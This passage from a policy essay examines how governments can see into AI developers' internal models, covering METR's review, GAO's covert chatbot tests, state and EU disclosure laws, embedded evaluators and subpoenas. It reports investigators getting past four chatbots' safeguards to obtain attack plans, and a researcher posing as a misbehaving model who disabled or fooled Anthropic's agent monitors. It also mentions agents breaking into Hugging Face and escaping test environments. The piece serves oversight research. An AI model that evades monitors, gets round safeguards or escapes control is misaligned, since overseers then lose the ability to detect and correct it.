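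With METR's review of 5 November, the decision depends on how the legislators worded the rule. If the rule counts the total speedup, METR's estimate of about two, with anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising, makes it roughly an even bet. If it counts only the part due to AI, which METR guesses is 80%, the total speedup *x* has to satisfy

1 + 0.8 × (x − 1) ≥ 2

so *x* must be at least 2.25. METR's best estimate falls short of that, though its range includes it.

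Whether the rule applies also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that it is below the threshold, the rule applies, and probably should have applied in August, since METR thought the models of July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own threshold. If the government has to show that the developer is above it, the rule might not have applied until Anthropic itself said so on 10 November, 88 days after the public report. With better access, the official would still have had to decide who has the burden of proof, but would have known in August that the decision was needed.

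### What a government can learn on its own

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, has tried to learn about AI models without help from their developers. It covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, and released the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid.

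All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got around them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked this information through their own research, surveillance and experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) also mentions mistakes in the plans, including misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden a target from view.

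No company could veto, redact or delay this report, which is its main advantage over most outside reviews of 2026. It shows that safeguards on four of the most widely used AI products failed against determined investigators. GAO's Kevin Walsh told the agency's own interviewer that the companies were not fully in control of these products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

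GAO's tests don't show how often the safeguards fail. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's trials were too few for statistical significance and that the results should not be used to rank the companies. If each attempt to get past the safeguards had the same chance *q* of succeeding, the probability of four successes in four trials would be q⁴, which is still about 5% when *q* is only 0.47. Four successes out of four are therefore compatible with safeguards that hold about half the time.

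GAO also had no comparison group. Anthropic objected that without one, nobody could tell how much the chatbots added to what a person could already find. GAO wrote that many of the details were available on the internet, but that AI had reduced weeks or months of work to hours. It did not measure this reduction, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that GAO considered any such measurement outside the scope of its investigation. The UK AI Security Institute's virus study had a comparison group, so it is better evidence of how much chatbots add.

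The results were also old by the time they came out, as they are for nearly any careful study of a chatbot. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) quotes a comment to ABC News in which OpenAI stressed that GAO had tested an older version months earlier. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses with its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report does not verify this, and replaying old requests is an easy test to pass, because a real attacker who met a new refusal would try something else.

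GAO could not answer some questions because it had no access to the companies' records. For example, two of the chatbots later removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safeguard or a fault. An engineer with the logs could probably have found out quickly. Investigators also cannot sign up to use a model that the company has not released.

GAO kept its prompts and methods secret so that nobody could copy them. As a result, Anthropic could not verify the findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results". This time a developer, like METR's readers, had to decide how far to trust a conclusion when the investigators had withheld the most important evidence for safety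 reasons.

Governments sometimes hold back results for worse reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people who said the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

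### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, have more access to the models than GAO had. Developers grant it under voluntary agreements, often before release. The US body signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Testers who cooperate with a developer can ask for a version without safeguards and spend their time on what the model can do, whereas GAO had to spend much of its time getting past refusals.

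The developer still decides which models to offer for testing and when. A planned launch is a natural time to offer one. If a company never intends to release a model, as Anthropic said of Model 2, there is no launch date to prompt anyone to ask for a test.

In June 2026, the White House intervened directly in model releases. It used export controls to stop Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after Amazon told it about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Zvi's *AI #173*. Later that month, it told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Officials were to approve access customer by customer in the meantime, Hashim recounts in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. He called this a de facto licensing regime. He thought it was right for the government to be acting at all, but pointed out that the government had no defined standard for a safe model.

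A government that can delay a model's launch can demand far more information from the developer than a voluntary agreement would provide. But the developer can still use the model for its own research during the delay, which may widen the gap between the models the company works with and those that outsiders can examine.

### What companies have to report

The table covers the main formal channels as they stood in early December 2026.

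| Channel | What officials can see | Who sees it | Compulsory? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and closed briefings in Congress | Answers to members' questions | The public, or members and staff if closed | Only under subpoena | Prosecution for lying, or for defying a subpoena |
| UK and US testing agreements | Models, often before release | Government testers, who publish some results | No | None |
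| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use, serious incidents | The public for frameworks and model reports; state officials for the rest | Yes, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
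| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documents, risk reports, anything relevant that the European Commission requests | The Commission's AI Office | The Act is; companies choose whether to sign the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No guaranteed information; companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Mainly the company and its auditor | No | None |

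SB 53 comes closest to giving officials a regular view of internal models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state keeps them out of public records, so they can contain more than a published report.

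SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The definition doesn't cover the pace of research, so a developer could send an honest summary every quarter, conclude each time that the risk was low, and never mention that its models had begun to improve twice as fast. Toner and colleagues think both SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal how far companies have automated their research.

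SB 53 is also weak on near misses. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were being evaluated at the time, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the law did not require it to report the attack, although it chose to disclose it. The EU code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with an initial report due within five days.

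Developers also write the frameworks that SB 53 holds them to. Nathan Calvin complains, in a post by Zvi that includes Dario Amodei's reply to him, that Anthropic created a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal models in its main policy without violating the framework it filed under the law.

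The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. However, most of the internal models relevant here are used only inside a company and outside the EU, and Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not cover such models.

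The thresholds exclude some developers. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, by a rough calculation from its published size and data. That is about a tenth of California's threshold and just below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, though reinforcement learning may have pushed the total above the EU threshold. Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about foreign companies that share nothing voluntarily.

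Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can ask for the records behind a statement, which an official who receives a summary usually cannot. But an audit against the company's own framework would check only what the framework covers, so Calvin's complaint applies to audits too. The White House accord also relies on an outside auditor. Six companies signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

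The federal government used to require more. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Toner and colleagues note that a president could use the same law again to make companies share information privately.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

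In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. METR had already tried this on a small scale. One of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose written reasoning the company can read, would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

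Nobody could have learned either fact from a risk report, because Anthropic did not know how its monitors would perform until someone attacked them. The reassuring fact depends on models continuing to write down their plans, which OpenAI's chief scientist thinks is becoming less reliable. An evaluator who stayed for years could notice that change as it happened.

The main objection is that the company decides which evaluators to admit, what they may see and, as in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, how much of what they hear from staff they may publish. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work for the government, have a legal right to enter, and move on after some years so that they do not become too close to the plant's staff. AI evaluators have none of these protections, and government officials have no right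 to their findings.

Companies have proposed giving outside assessments more legal weight. In June, Google called for government-supervised audits of frontier models. In September, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement from Cimino explaining the draft.

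The draft would also have overridden parts of state law. Cimino argued that it should do so only narrowly, and in exchange for a national standard that was stronger overall. Zvi thought the proposed standard was far too weak to justify this, and Calvin complained that the bill made it extremely hard for the government to block anything. An evaluator's report could become the government's main evidence in court, so a developer that chose its own evaluator would have great influence over the case against it. Cimino said Anthropic wanted the states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

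### Asking every company the same questions

Officials could not compare developers on automated research even if they collected everything the developers now publish about it, because Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run.

Toner and colleagues list indicators that every developer could report, including the size and complexity of the tasks staff hand to AI, the amount of computing power used for experiments designed mostly by AI, and the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. Of the indicators from inside companies, workshop participants considered two especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now: researchers' impressions of how their work is changing, and direct measurement of progress in training methods. The choice of researchers' impressions is surprising after METR's experience with surveys,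 and Toner and colleagues acknowledge that such impressions sometimes mislead.

For that measurement, a company can compare how much computing power its old and new methods need to reach the same prediction error:

multiplier = computing power with the old method / computing power with the new method

If last year's method needed 100 units and this year's needs 25, the multiplier is 4. These gains multiply, so a company that continued at the same pace would gain another factor of 4 next year, and one that doubled its pace would gain a factor of 16, or two years' progress at the old rate. An official could therefore apply a rule about doubling to this number with less argument than to a staff survey. However, the measure doesn't show why progress sped up, and it covers only pretraining unless companies agree on a similar measure for reinforcement learning.

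Any fixed list of what developers must report will become outdated, as Toner and colleagues point out. A law written in 2024 might have required the share of code that AI writes, but officials would now learn very little from that figure. Letting a regulator revise the list every year would largely solve this problem. Toner and colleagues also note that information from inside companies tends to lag behind events, so even a perfect quarterly form would describe the previous quarter.

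*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and two coauthors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code. Whenever a company begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that this use is safe. To limit the work, the company could usually report on only its most capable or riskiest internal model. It would share details about threats from its own staff mainly with regulators, in confidence.

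The timing is the most useful part of the proposal, because the argument for safety would come when staff start using the model. System cards usually appear at launch, when staff may already have used the model for weeks, as they had with Mythos Preview.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) made a broader proposal, under which developers would extend their safety policies to internal models, set rules for who may use them and for what, give an oversight body a say in these decisions, and share selected information with the government. These measures would leave a record that an official could later ask for. They would also slow a company's daily work more than a report does, and the company would have to enforce most of them itself.

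### Secrets, cost and staff

Trade secrets are a better reason to keep information from the public than from officials. Drug companies show regulators how they make their products, and regulators keep those details confidential. Toner and colleagues suggest that AI companies similarly give sensitive details to the government and a more general report to everyone else. Whistleblower protection would provide some check on what companies put in either version.

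Security is a more serious worry. A government office that held details of every leading developer's methods would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and one break-in could do as much damage as several at the companies. This is a good argument against collecting training recipes, but it hardly applies to how long a model has been used internally or how many times an agent escaped from its test environment.

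Some workshop participants with government experience objected that companies had been willing to share information with agencies informally, and that strict legal duties might make them more careful by giving their lawyers control over what they say. Anthropic's openness with METR, which no law required, supports this. But a company can stop sharing informally whenever the news gets worse, which is when officials most need the information. Requiring companies to disclose a short list of facts, and leaving everything else to informal talks, would lose some candour but still leave officials with some information if the talks ended.

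Reviews do not need many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks. Four such reviews a year at each of five developers would take

2.5 × 11 × 4 × 5 = 550 weeks

of work, or about a dozen full-time staff. That leaves out managers, lawyers and the time of the developers' own experts, on whom METR relied heavily, but a government could easily afford it.

Finding the dozen is much harder. Hashim, who worries that developers are hiring away their best-informed critics, points out that US professors of philosophy, political science and economics earn median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Governments have to compete with the same offers. Access to the companies' newest models may attract recruits even more than money does. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI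 who moved to OpenAI, argued that decisions hidden inside companies would matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. A regulator with a real right to see internal models could attract recruits in the same way.

### Subpoenas and the hearings of 2027

Congress can demand more information from developers without a new law. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi took up the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and for whatever else the company and Amodei know. A committee can compel a company to hand over documents even if they contain trade secrets, and can read them in private.

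A subpoena works best when the committee knows what to ask for. METR's full report is an ideal target because it already exists, is short enough to read, and was written by people who had sorted the evidence. A demand for "all records on AI safety" would produce a huge number of files that few committee staff could interpret. A company can also fight a subpoena or answer it slowly, and six months later the documents would describe old models. Companies that expect subpoenas may write less down, which would hurt their own safety teams as well as Congress.

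Members of Congress have been asking relevant questions for some time. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which one member raised the risks of automated AI research and another raised the need for outsiders to verify safety standards. But members usually have only a few minutes each, and a witness can truthfully answer a vague question about "your models" by discussing only the released ones.

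Hassan will become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. She has said that one of the committee's first hearings will be on AI risks and that she is considering requiring more rigorous safety testing. The GAO report that prompted her announcement covers publicly available chatbots. Her committee could also ask about systems that are not public. To make its questions hard to evade, it could have each company state under oath the date its staff began using its most capable model, whether any government has tested that model, and how many times since then an agent has gained unauthorized access.
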